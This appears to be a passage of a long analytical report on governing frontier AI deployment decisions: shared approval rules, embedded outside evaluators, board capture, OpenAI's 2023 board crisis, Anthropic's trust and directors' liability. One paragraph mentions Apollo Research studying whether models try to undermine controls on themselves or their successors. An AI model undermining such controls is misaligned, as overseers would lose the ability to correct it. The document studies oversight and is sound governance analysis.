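| Internal safety group | OpenAI has one, and the White House accord calls for an internal team | No, OpenAI's group recommends |
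| Board committee | OpenAI's foundation has one, and the accord calls for one at each signatory | OpenAI's can; the accord gives the others no such power |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Working at Anthropic, with pilots at OpenAI | No, they investigate and report |
| Outside auditors under the accord | Each company chooses its own | No, they assess and report |
| Government reviewers | Developers may submit models voluntarily | No |

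Only OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is both outside management and explicitly able to stop a release. Under k-of-n approval, a release could no longer proceed just because the committee didn't object. At least k of the n approvers would have to approve it, whether or not the committee was among them.

#### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. His first step was for every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Altman then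 said OpenAI would adopt it too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*), but neither company promised the evaluators a veto.

In October, Anthropic began giving METR, an outside evaluator, access to its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

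Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish. A designer would need to know which tier each of a company's evaluators is in before treating them as equals.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited in time and scope. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The study covers training, evaluations and internal deployment, so it starts well before a release. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods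 and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, and that OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to. METR has more freedom in one of its two OpenAI assessments, where it can decide what to investigate. Another evaluator, Transluce, plans a 2027 study of how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. The findings would be useful to anyone designing an approval rule, but the study gives Transluce no part in the decision.

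These teams are candidates for a vote because they know more than most outside directors could learn, but voting could make them less independent. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and a vote would give them a stronger reason to choose lenient ones. An evaluator that had approved a model would also have its reputation tied to that model, and might be slower to report a problem later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators need independence and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but none of these safeguards addresses who picks the evaluator.

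A better arrangement might give evaluators control over the evidence instead of a vote. The approvers couldn't decide until an evaluator had confirmed that the company tested the version it wants to deploy and had shown them the full results. To stop an evaluator from blocking a deployment by never reporting, the approvers could request a replacement after a fixed period. A board committee that the chief executive can't dismiss should appoint both the original evaluator and any replacement.

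#### Auditors under the White House accord

Under the accord, outside auditors assess whether the signatories' controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. A signatory can therefore choose its auditor and, to a large extent, what the auditor tests.

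An auditor also judges something different from an approver, because a company's controls may all work as designed while a new model is still too dangerous to deploy. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's text, which allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law that only codified these steps would make the reports compulsory but wouldn't require anyone's consent.

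#### Government reviewers

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily submit their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order with a 90-day window on 21 May. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from David Sacks and from Musk and Zuckerberg, who control companies whose models the government would have reviewed. All three argued that the longer window would slow American companies in their competition with China.

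Amodei proposed something much stronger in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay also from June that compared the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions. According to The Decoder, he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

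Such an agency would depend less on the company than any other approver, but it would not be independent of the president. Giving it one vote among five, rather than a veto, would limit what a president could demand in return for the agency's consent. But it would be odd for a law to let four private approvers outvote a safety regulator, so an agency with legal power to block models would probably act separately from the company's vote.

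### The Microsoft and OpenAI joint board

Microsoft and OpenAI tried a form of shared approval several years ago. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and built products on its models, and the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before release.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had done so without the joint board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests used the model. It later confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, but said approval came afterwards.

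OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the joint board had decided. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, that Altman told them the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found approval for only one. Another director reportedly learned about the tests in India from an employee, not from Altman.

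These accounts rest largely on former insiders, several of whom had fallen out with OpenAI's management. But even in Microsoft's version, a model reached the public before the reviewers had seen it, and no technical control prevented this. Approval after release is also a much weaker check, because refusing it means withdrawing a model that customers already use. Two changes would have helped. Microsoft could have set its servers to run only models with the board's signature, and OpenAI's directors could have had direct access to the board's record of approvals.

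### Deadlines, silence and emergencies

Approvers need a deadline, or any of them could block a deployment by doing nothing. The deadline has to leave enough time to read the evidence. A company might allow 30 days for a new model and seven for a change to one the approvers already know. The period should start when the approvers have the complete test results. Otherwise, managers could announce the deployment to them on the first day and send the results on the last. If managers submit several models at once, the approvers should be able to extend the deadline.

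The rule must also specify what happens when an approver doesn't answer. Suppose each of the five approvers in the earlier example, without shared capture, has a 10% chance of failing to reply in time. Under a three-of-five rule, counting silence as consent raises the chance that a dangerous deployment gets through from 5.8% to about 14%. Counting silence as refusal raises the chance that the company is wrongly stopped from 0.9% to about 5%. Refusal is the safer default for a deployment that the company can't reverse, but silence could count as consent for a small update that the company can withdraw within an hour.

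Each squadron of America's Minuteman missiles had five launch centres, and a launch normally took commands from two. If only one sent the command, the missiles would still launch after a delay unless another centre cancelled it. The designers chose this riskier default because an enemy attack might have destroyed the other four centres. That reason doesn't apply to an AI company, where an approver who doesn't reply is more likely to be busy. The company can instead require each approver to name a deputy.

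Empty seats cause a similar problem. If two of the five seats are vacant and the rule requires a majority of those in office, two approvals are enough, and the risk that a dangerous deployment passes rises to about 10%. A charter that always requires three approvals avoids this. It also gives managers a reason to fill the seats, because until they do, all three remaining approvers would have to agree.

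Emergencies need separate rules for pausing and deploying a model. Any one approver could be allowed to order a short pause, but urgent deployments are harder to write rules for. Suppose criminals have found a way around a model's safeguards, and the company has a corrected version ready that the approvers haven't seen. Two approvals might be enough to release the corrected version for seven days, after which the company would have to withdraw it unless a third approver agreed. This exception should never cover downloadable weights. Someone other than the chief executive should decide whether an emergency exists, because a chief executive may see a rival's launch as one.

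### Splitting a deployment

If approval is required for any release to more than a million users, managers can avoid it by offering a model to 900,000 people in each of several countries. They can also release it through a partner, call it a test, or add its abilities in small updates. Microsoft's Indian trial had some of these features, whatever the company's motive.

Some bank customers have long done the same thing with cash. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, so these customers split a large deposit into several smaller ones. Banks therefore add up each customer's cash transactions over the day, and splitting them to avoid a report is a crime.

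An AI company's charter could borrow both rules. It would require the company to count all users of a model together, including those of partners and subsidiaries, and to compare each version with the last one approved. A trial would count as a deployment as soon as anyone outside the company could use the model. If managers split a deployment to avoid review, the approvers could treat every part as unapproved and order the company to withdraw it.

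Managers could also resubmit a rejected proposal until it passes. Suppose the 20% chance of a wrong yes comes from honest mistakes that approvers make independently on each attempt, rather than from lasting capture. A dangerous deployment then has a 5.8% chance of getting three of five approvals on one attempt, but a 26% chance of getting them at least once in five attempts. After a refusal, managers should have to show what they have changed in the model or its safeguards, and approvers should see the earlier votes and reasons before voting again.

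## How leaders win over the bodies meant to check them

Under a three-of-five rule, a leader who wants to deploy something dangerous has to win over only three approvers. A body meant to check a company's leaders is captured when it does what those leaders want. This can happen without bribes. The leader may have picked members who already agreed with him, or the members may depend on him for information, income or the survival of the company.

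Most of the evidence comes from listed American companies, where researchers can see whether directors dismiss a chief executive after poor results. Nobody has comparable records of whether boards stop dangerous products. The studies are therefore a better guide to how directors lose their independence than to what an AI company's board would do about safety.

### Choosing the members

*CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) studied American companies in the mid-1990s. Companies appointed fewer independent outsiders, and more "gray" outsiders with conflicts of interest, when the chief executive sat on the committee that nominated directors or when there was no such committee. Share prices also reacted less favourably to new independent directors if the chief executive had helped choose them, which suggests that investors expected less of those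 directors.

Companies that let the chief executive choose directors may differ in other ways too. Guo and Masulis had a better comparison, because new rules in the early 2000s forced some companies to make their boards or nominating committees more independent, while others already complied. At the companies that had to change, the chief executive's job came to depend more on performance. Making the nominating committee independent strengthened this link even where the board was already independent, and strengthened it most where the chief executive had sat on the committee.

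A chief executive who is not on the committee can still influence its choices. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measured the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, which they call co-option. They studied companies in the S&P 1500, a broad American index, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were formally independent, but 47% had joined under the current chief executive.

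The study then estimated the link between poor share returns and a chief executive being forced out. This link weakened by almost two thirds when co-option rose from its average by one standard deviation, or 32 percentage points. It nearly vanished on boards where every director had arrived under the chief executive. The share of independent directors made no clear difference to the link. Pay and capital spending also rose with co-option.

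Long-serving chief executives naturally have more co-opted boards, so Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option that length of service explained, and the result held. They had to guess which departures were forced, and counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60. Their measure of co-option also relies only on dates, so it can be wrong about individuals. It would count Helen Toner as co-opted because she joined OpenAI's board in 2021, when Altman was already chief executive, yet she voted to dismiss him two years later.

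*The bright side of co‐opted boards* links friendly directors to more innovation, possibly because chief executives who worry less about their pay and jobs can attempt riskier research. The same security could help an AI company's leader delay a profitable launch or take a reckless risk.

Legal tests of independence mostly leave out who chose a director, so an outsider has to check this separately. Appointment dates are usually public, but they reveal little at a company whose founder is still in charge, because nearly every director joined after the founder. Knowing who proposed each candidate, who could have rejected them, and how long seats stay empty is more useful. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's directors left seats empty in 2023 because they couldn't agree on new members.

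### Controlling what members see

A chief executive may tell a tough board less than a friendly one. Adams and Ferreira (2007) modelled this choice in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. If he shares more information, the directors can advise him better, but they can also supervise him more closely. Making a board more independent without giving it other sources of information could therefore leave it knowing less.

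Toner said in 2024 that OpenAI's directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She is not a neutral witness, but her account is consistent with the trouble the directors had finding out what the joint board with Microsoft had approved.

An oversight body may be seeing only what managers want it to see if it learns of major decisions when the public does, as Meta's Oversight Board apparently did in January 2025. Other signs are that its published reports cite only material that managers supplied, or that it has never postponed a decision to ask for more evidence.

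### Paying and befriending members

Chief executives tend to favour candidates who share their views or social ties, according to research by Hwang and Kim (2009) that Coles and colleagues cite. The same research found that chief executives with personal connections to directors were paid more, and that their pay and jobs depended less on results.

*Not clawing the hand that feeds you* studies clawbacks, rules that let a company take back an executive's pay, for instance after it corrects false accounts. Boards with more co-opted directors were less likely to adopt them. The gap was wider if a co-opted director sat on the pay committee, and wider still if the company was more likely to need the rule. These boards avoided clawbacks most where the chief executive had the most to lose, which a general dislike of clawbacks would not easily explain.

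Outsiders can trace an overseer's financial ties to a leader more easily than a friendship between them. Listed companies disclose directors' fees and many of the directors' dealings with the company. Outsiders can look for fees that make up much of an overseer's income, investments held jointly with the leader, or a later job at one of the leader's other businesses. A private company may publish none of this about the members of its safety committee.

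### Threatening to leave with the staff

Directors may give way to a leader because they fear losing him. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models the existing directors and the chief executive as negotiating, openly or otherwise, over who fills each vacant seat. If he seems much better than any likely successor, the directors have more to lose from a quarrel. He can then bargain for new members who will supervise him less, which weakens the board without anyone acting improperly.

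In *CEO-Board Dynamics*, Graham, Kim and Leary (2019) studied records of more than 16,000 American chief executives from 1918 to 2011. They found that boards became less independent the longer a chief executive served, especially after good results. But the share of independent directors fell by only about 0.14 percentage points a year, so a board of ten would take about 70 years to lose one independent director.

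The decline disappeared after the exchanges required independent boards in the early 2000s. Long-serving chief executives then became more likely to also chair the board, so some may have found another way to reduce supervision. The study also found that when a chief executive died in office, the share price did about 3% better if that person had been powerful, meaning a founder, a board chair or someone with long service, than if they had been less powerful. If powerful chief executives had gained their power only through ability, investors should have regretted losing them more. Graham and colleagues take this as a sign that some had become entrenched.

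#### OpenAI in November 2023

A leader is harder to replace if the staff would leave with him. OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders, while Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley were independent. Only a majority of the board could add or remove directors, according to The Star's *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* (2023), so investors had no vote.

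Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman on 17 November. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. According to Fortune, Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, then tried to rehire both men, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Nearly all the staff then signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Sutskever changed sides to support Altman's return.

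Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, helped negotiate Altman's reinstatement. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. The Information lists Microsoft as a non-voting observer on the board. Altman later regained his board seat when three more directors joined.

OpenAI's old board had the formal authority it needed, but using it might have left the directors in charge of a company with no staff. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson writes that the new board members press the company harder for investor returns and that another sudden dismissal of the chief executive is unlikely.

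An outsider can check for this kind of dependence before a crisis. A company is vulnerable if it has no credible successor to its leader, if an investor could hire most of the staff at once, or if employees expect to sell shares soon at a price that depends on the leader staying.

### The "amoral drift" argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the idea of amoral drift with listed companies in mind. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because it plans to raise profits by polluting. Each small shareholder may dislike pollution but know that one vote won't decide the outcome, so most sell. Directors who want to keep control may then have the company start polluting, to make it less attractive to a bidder.

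*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but gave shares to employees and suppliers they couldn't do without. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profit as much as any investor does, and they can cripple the company by leaving.

OpenAI's employees had money at stake. During the crisis, outside investors were backing out of buying employees' shares and were considering valuing the company at zero. In February 2024, employees were able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft also had power through its servers. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would stop if Microsoft cut them off.

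This doesn't establish why the staff revolted, and the chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened. Fortune described the board as fairly small and inexperienced. The directors accused Altman of lacking candour but gave no details, so employees might have rebelled even if they had owned nothing. Over nine in ten signed the letter, so unless nearly all of them had large holdings, many signers had relatively little at stake.

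Employees with shares don't always push for profit, as the letters on pacing AI development and on military contracts showed. But signing those letters was a much smaller sacrifice than quitting, and the signers weren't trying to overturn a board's decision. Whatever the staff's motives were, the chapter convincingly makes the narrower point that restricting shareholders gives a board no protection against people who can take away the company's talent or computers.

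Its larger claim, that drift towards profit may be inevitable, has mixed support. OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years and dropped the word "safely" when it restructured (Gioino, 2026). In May 2026, a former director who had voted to dismiss Altman and an expert on nonprofits suggested in court that the company wasn't properly fulfilling its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But they testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns a rival. However, the conditions that state attorneys general negotiated in 2025 put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit in safety decisions, so outside law can apparently slow the drift.

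### Rewriting the rules

A leader who has survived one attempt to remove him may try to make the next one harder. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026) describes a report by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's expert witness. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, dismissing OpenAI's chief executive reportedly takes two thirds of the directors who aren't employees. Before that, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The article is a short secondary account of evidence from one side of a lawsuit, so its claims are worth checking against the bylaws.

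The new rule also takes votes away from Altman and any other executives on the board, so the increase in the threshold is smaller than it sounds. The table compares the two rules on boards of different sizes, assuming every eligible director votes.

| Board | Votes needed under a simple majority of all directors | Votes needed under two thirds of non-employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023: three outsiders, three employees | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
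| Six outsiders and the chief executive | 4 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| Ten outsiders and the chief executive | 6 of 11 | 7 of 10 |

The board had seven voting members in May 2026. If Altman was one of them and the only employee, the second row applies, and the new rule did not change the number of outsiders needed to dismiss him. The rule would have made dismissing him easier on the 2023 board, but it would protect him on a larger board of outsiders.

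Drecksler also reports Schizer's estimate that Altman could survive with the support of two other directors. That would be right if Altman could vote, since removing him would take five of seven votes. If he can't vote, he needs the support of three of the six outside directors.

Rule changes are the easiest form of capture to detect if the company publishes its documents. Readers can compare each version with the last and look for a higher threshold for removing the leader, a lower one for replacing the leader's critics, or a weaker statement of the company's purpose. Changes made during a large restructuring deserve the closest reading, because other parts of the deal will get most of the attention. OpenAI's new threshold drew press coverage seven months after it was adopted, when it came up in a court case.

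### Countermeasures and their weaknesses

Guo and Masulis's study directly supports keeping the chief executive out of appointments. The case for the other measures depends mainly on reasoning about incentives.

#### Outside appointment

If an outside body chooses the members, the leader has to influence that body instead. This takes longer and may be easier to notice, but the outside body needs protection too. Anthropic's trustees elect each other, which keeps managers out of the choice but would also let a majority friendly to managers choose equally friendly successors. The company's lawyers say that the company and some large groups of stockholders can sue to enforce the trust. The *Amoral Drift* chapter points out, however, that stockholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something unsafe but profitable.

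Choosing the first members deserves the most effort. Graham and colleagues found that a board's initial independence was by far the best predictor of its independence decades later.

#### Staggered single terms

A leader can't use reappointment to influence a member who is limited to one term. Staggering the terms also slows a leader who influences every appointment. On a board of five with one seat opening every two years, he would need up to six years to get a majority. But staggering only delays capture, because the average chief executive in Coles and colleagues' sample had served for about eight years, and founders often stay much longer.

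Staggering also protects members whom the leader has already won over. Coles and colleagues cite earlier work linking staggered boards to entrenched chief executives, since shareholders can't replace all the directors at once. A member limited to one term may also start thinking about a job with the company as the term nears its end. Banning such jobs for several years would help but would put off some candidates. The rules should also let an outsider fill any seat left empty for more than, say, 60 days. When the *Amoral Drift* chapter appeared, two of Anthropic's trustees had stepped down and nobody had replaced them.

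#### Staff and money of their own

An oversight body depends less on a company's managers if it has its own researchers and a prepaid fund. But the researchers may hope to work for the company later, probably for far more money. They also need access to the company's models and computers, which the managers can restrict without cutting the body's budget. The founding documents should therefore specify the body's access as well as its funding.

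#### Direct access to employees

Directors who speak to staff without managers present can learn about problems that never reach the official papers and judge how staff would react to a dismissal. The *Amoral Drift* chapter suggests that OpenAI's board may have misjudged that reaction because the board was so far from daily work. Asking employees about Altman's removal would have warned him, but a sensitive question is less conspicuous when directors meet staff regularly to discuss many subjects. Managers shouldn't choose whom the directors meet, and directors should remember that employees with shares have interests of their own.

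#### Whistleblower channels

An employee may have evidence that no director has thought to ask for. Reporting it through the company's lawyers or personnel department gives managers a chance to identify the employee and prepare a reply, so reports should go straight to the independent body. Even then, it is difficult to keep the employee anonymous if only four people knew about a test.

Companies can also use money to silence people. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. A company's rules should ban such agreements in advance and protect people who report a reasonable concern that turns out to be wrong. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so the oversight body needs enough staff to investigate them.

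#### Public notice of rule changes

A company could be required to publish any proposed governance change 60 days ahead, with the old and new wording side by side and the number of votes needed under each. That would give employees, investors and regulators time to object. Notice alone can't stop a leader who is willing to accept the criticism, so an outside body that the leader can't replace needs the power to block the change. Managers may also try to avoid the notice requirement by calling a change urgent or moving it into a private contract. The requirement should therefore cover side agreements, and an emergency change should expire unless the outside body confirms it.

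#### Reducing the cost of losing the leader

None of the measures described so far would stop the staff from leaving with a popular leader. The *Amoral Drift* chapter suggests paying employees partly in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals over about three years. But safety is hard to measure, and some harm might appear long after the employees are paid. Whoever measured it would also become a target for capture.

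The chapter's other idea is to borrow money on unusual terms and pay employees in cash. One kind of bond wouldn't have to be repaid if the company met its social goals. Another would pay low interest but convert into shares if the company abandoned its mission, and the new shares would make existing ones less valuable. Few investors may want to buy either, given how much money AI companies need.

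A board can also prepare to dismiss a leader by keeping a successor ready and having the company buy computing power from more than one supplier. It should be able to explain the dismissal to staff the same day. A successor may become the leader's ally or leave for a competitor, and some reasons for the dismissal will be confidential. But OpenAI's directors began their dispute with neither a lasting replacement nor a public account of what Altman had done.

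## Who answers for a decision that several people share

Even a body that no leader has captured can make a bad decision, and it may then be hard to hold anyone responsible. A chief executive who releases a dangerous model alone is clearly to blame, but if a safety team recommends the release, an evaluator confirms the tests and three of five approvers vote yes, each of them can blame the others.

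The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning responsibility for a shared decision the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People usually blame someone for an outcome if that person's act or omission helped cause it and neither ignorance nor compulsion excuses them. When many people contribute, each may seem to fail one of these conditions. For example, one approver's vote may not have been needed, the evaluator may only have given advice, the engineer may have followed instructions, and the chief executive may never have heard about a failed test. Thompson argued for judging each person by their own contribution, rather than blaming whoever was in charge or blaming the whole organisation equally.

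Sharing a decision can make punishment impossible, because no one person did enough wrong for a court or an employer to act. It can also make people less careful beforehand, because nobody feels that the outcome depends on them. And it can leave the public without an explanation, because five people may vote yes for five different reasons. One of these problems can occur without the others. If a board resigns after an accident, its members have faced a consequence, but they may never explain their reasoning.

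### Do people care less when their vote matters less?

Falk, Neuber and Szech tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Each participant could take €10 and have a laboratory mouse killed, or give up the money and save the mouse. In one version, people decided alone about a single mouse. In the other, groups of eight decided simultaneously, and if at least one member chose the money, all eight mice died. A little under half of those deciding alone chose the money, compared with nearly six in ten of those in groups.

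A group member could save the mice only if the other seven all refused the money. If each had a 50% chance of refusing, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Participants' beliefs about whether their choice would matter explained much of the difference. A second experiment, with a charity instead of the mice, gave a similar result, and the effect grew when participants repeated the task.

The group's rule was extreme because any single member could cause the harm. On a board of five where three must approve, a member's vote decides the outcome if exactly two of the other four vote yes. That happens about 38% of the time if each of them has a 50% chance of approving, but only 5% of the time if each has a 90% chance. Members are therefore most likely to feel that their votes don't matter when approval looks certain. If all five must approve, and each of the others still has a 90% chance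 of approving, a member's vote decides the outcome 66% of the time, though unanimity has other drawbacks.

Directors also differ from the participants in ways that probably weaken the effect. They discuss a decision before voting, they have legal duties, and colleagues can hold a recorded vote against them even if it didn't change the outcome. But recording votes doesn't make any vote more decisive, and a director who doesn't expect to be questioned about the record may ignore it. The experiment is good evidence that diffused responsibility can change behaviour, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a board.

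### The Ben & Jerry's dispute

Many proposals for AI companies protect directors from shareholders so that they can put safety ahead of profit. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) warn that such directors answer to nobody, using the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's as their main example. They argue that the directors may do too much, hurting both investors and the mission, whereas critics usually fear that directors will do too little.

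When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give nine of the eleven board seats to independent directors. These directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements privately.

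In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract after 2022. It added that it would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive had included that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement didn't reflect its position. Readers couldn't tell from the announcement whose decision it was.

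At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever's shares. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value over a short period, though it also published disappointing results around that time. In June 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. This was the opposite of what the directors wanted, and they sued Unilever twice.

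Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a retroactive nine-year limit on the service of Ben & Jerry's directors, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the board's eight members had then left, and that the two who stayed had links to the parent company. CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry’s board* (2026) reports that Magnum accused Mittal of serious misconduct, while the co-founder Ben Cohen accused Magnum of dismantling the board. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

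Fried and Reiter also count OpenAI's 2023 attempt to dismiss Altman as a failure of this kind. But they know of only three companies that have combined investors with such directors, so their evidence is thin. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

The Ben & Jerry's case supports another reading. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that the danger to such a company's mission is an unchecked parent company. Unilever was able to reverse the board's decision by transferring the Israeli business without the board's consent. On this view, the directors had enough power to start an expensive fight but too little to carry out their decision. Both readings fit the facts, and both suggest that authority was badly divided. The licence was part of both operations, which Unilever controlled, and the brand, which the board was supposed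 to protect.

### Anthropic's "kill switch"

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic reduced this risk by giving investors a way to remove its trustees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the trust's legal architects, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. They describe this power to amend as a "failsafe" that protects stockholders. Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch, because stockholders could presumably use it to dismiss the trustees and the directors those trustees had appointed.

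Fried and Reiter say the size of the majority investors need to change the trust isn't public, but ailabwatch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports finding voting thresholds for such changes in an older version of the company's charter. Fried and Reiter expect investors to use this power only against unreasonable trustees, partly because removing trustees while humanity was in danger would provoke public criticism. They also accept that the threat of removal makes the trustees less able to pursue their mission. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* takes that worry further.

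The November 2026 listing changed who could use such a power, because the founders now control 50.1% of the general vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also creates Class E stock for other employees, which may matter if, as the blogger thezvi believes, founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees' Class E votes, thezvi adds, depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. According to Reuters, the filing also provides for the possibility that the trust's special stock will cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

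Shareholders therefore still seem to have some way to override the trust, but it probably doesn't protect investors as Fried and Reiter described. If votes on an override are counted as they are on general matters, public shareholders can't use it without the founders. The override was meant to protect investors from the trustees, but it would then mainly protect the founders, whom the trustees are supposed to check. The exact votes required are worth confirming in the charter that took effect at the listing.

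The arrangement could change again when the founders leave. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which both the founders' and the employees' special stock disappear. Unless the charter then gives other shareholders an override, the trustees could become as insulated as Ben & Jerry's directors once were.

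### Shareholders are not the people at risk

The best reply to Fried and Reiter is that shareholders are the wrong people to hold safety directors to account. Shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, while a dangerous model could harm millions of people who own none. According to the International Business Times, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could cause damage too large to insure. Victims would go uncompensated for any damage the company couldn't pay for. Shareholders who could dismiss cautious directors would therefore be deciding how much risk other people should bear.

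Fried and Reiter's complaint about directors who answer only to themselves still applies. Neither the people at risk from Anthropic's models nor a public shareholder can remove a trustee. A designer could meet both objections by letting a state attorney general or an elected panel of users and citizens ask a court to remove a director who ignores the mission. The court should not be able to remove a director just for making an unpopular decision. The attorneys general already have some such power over OpenAI's foundation, though Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the resources or political support to use it well.

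### Who can be sued

American law gives shareholders more ways to hold directors liable than it gives victims. But the business judgment rule would usually protect Delaware directors who approved a release that went badly. A company's charter can also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

Failing to monitor a serious risk can put directors in greater legal danger. Under a standard that began with the *Caremark* case in 1996, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or if they ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sue its directors after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over the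 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. An AI company's board that received no regular reports on model safety would be vulnerable to the same claim.

Damages in these cases normally go to the company, because the law treats the company as the injured party. Being a public benefit corporation doesn't change this. Under the Delaware statute, which Fried and Reiter quote, directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because those outsiders have an interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by an Anthropic model might sue the company, but couldn't sue its directors for balancing profit and safety badly.

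Outside approvers don't automatically share the directors' liability. An evaluator or ethics board usually owes the company whatever their contract specifies. In many American states, someone who agrees to perform a safety check and does it carelessly can also be liable to a stranger who is physically harmed as a result, but the victim has to show that the check made a difference. European courts reached different results in cases against TÜV Rheinland, which had certified the quality system of a French company that sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim in 2017, but a French appeals court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

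A government reviewer has more protection from lawsuits. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal law barred claims over the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an aircraft that later caught fire. Adding a government approver therefore might not give victims anyone else to sue.

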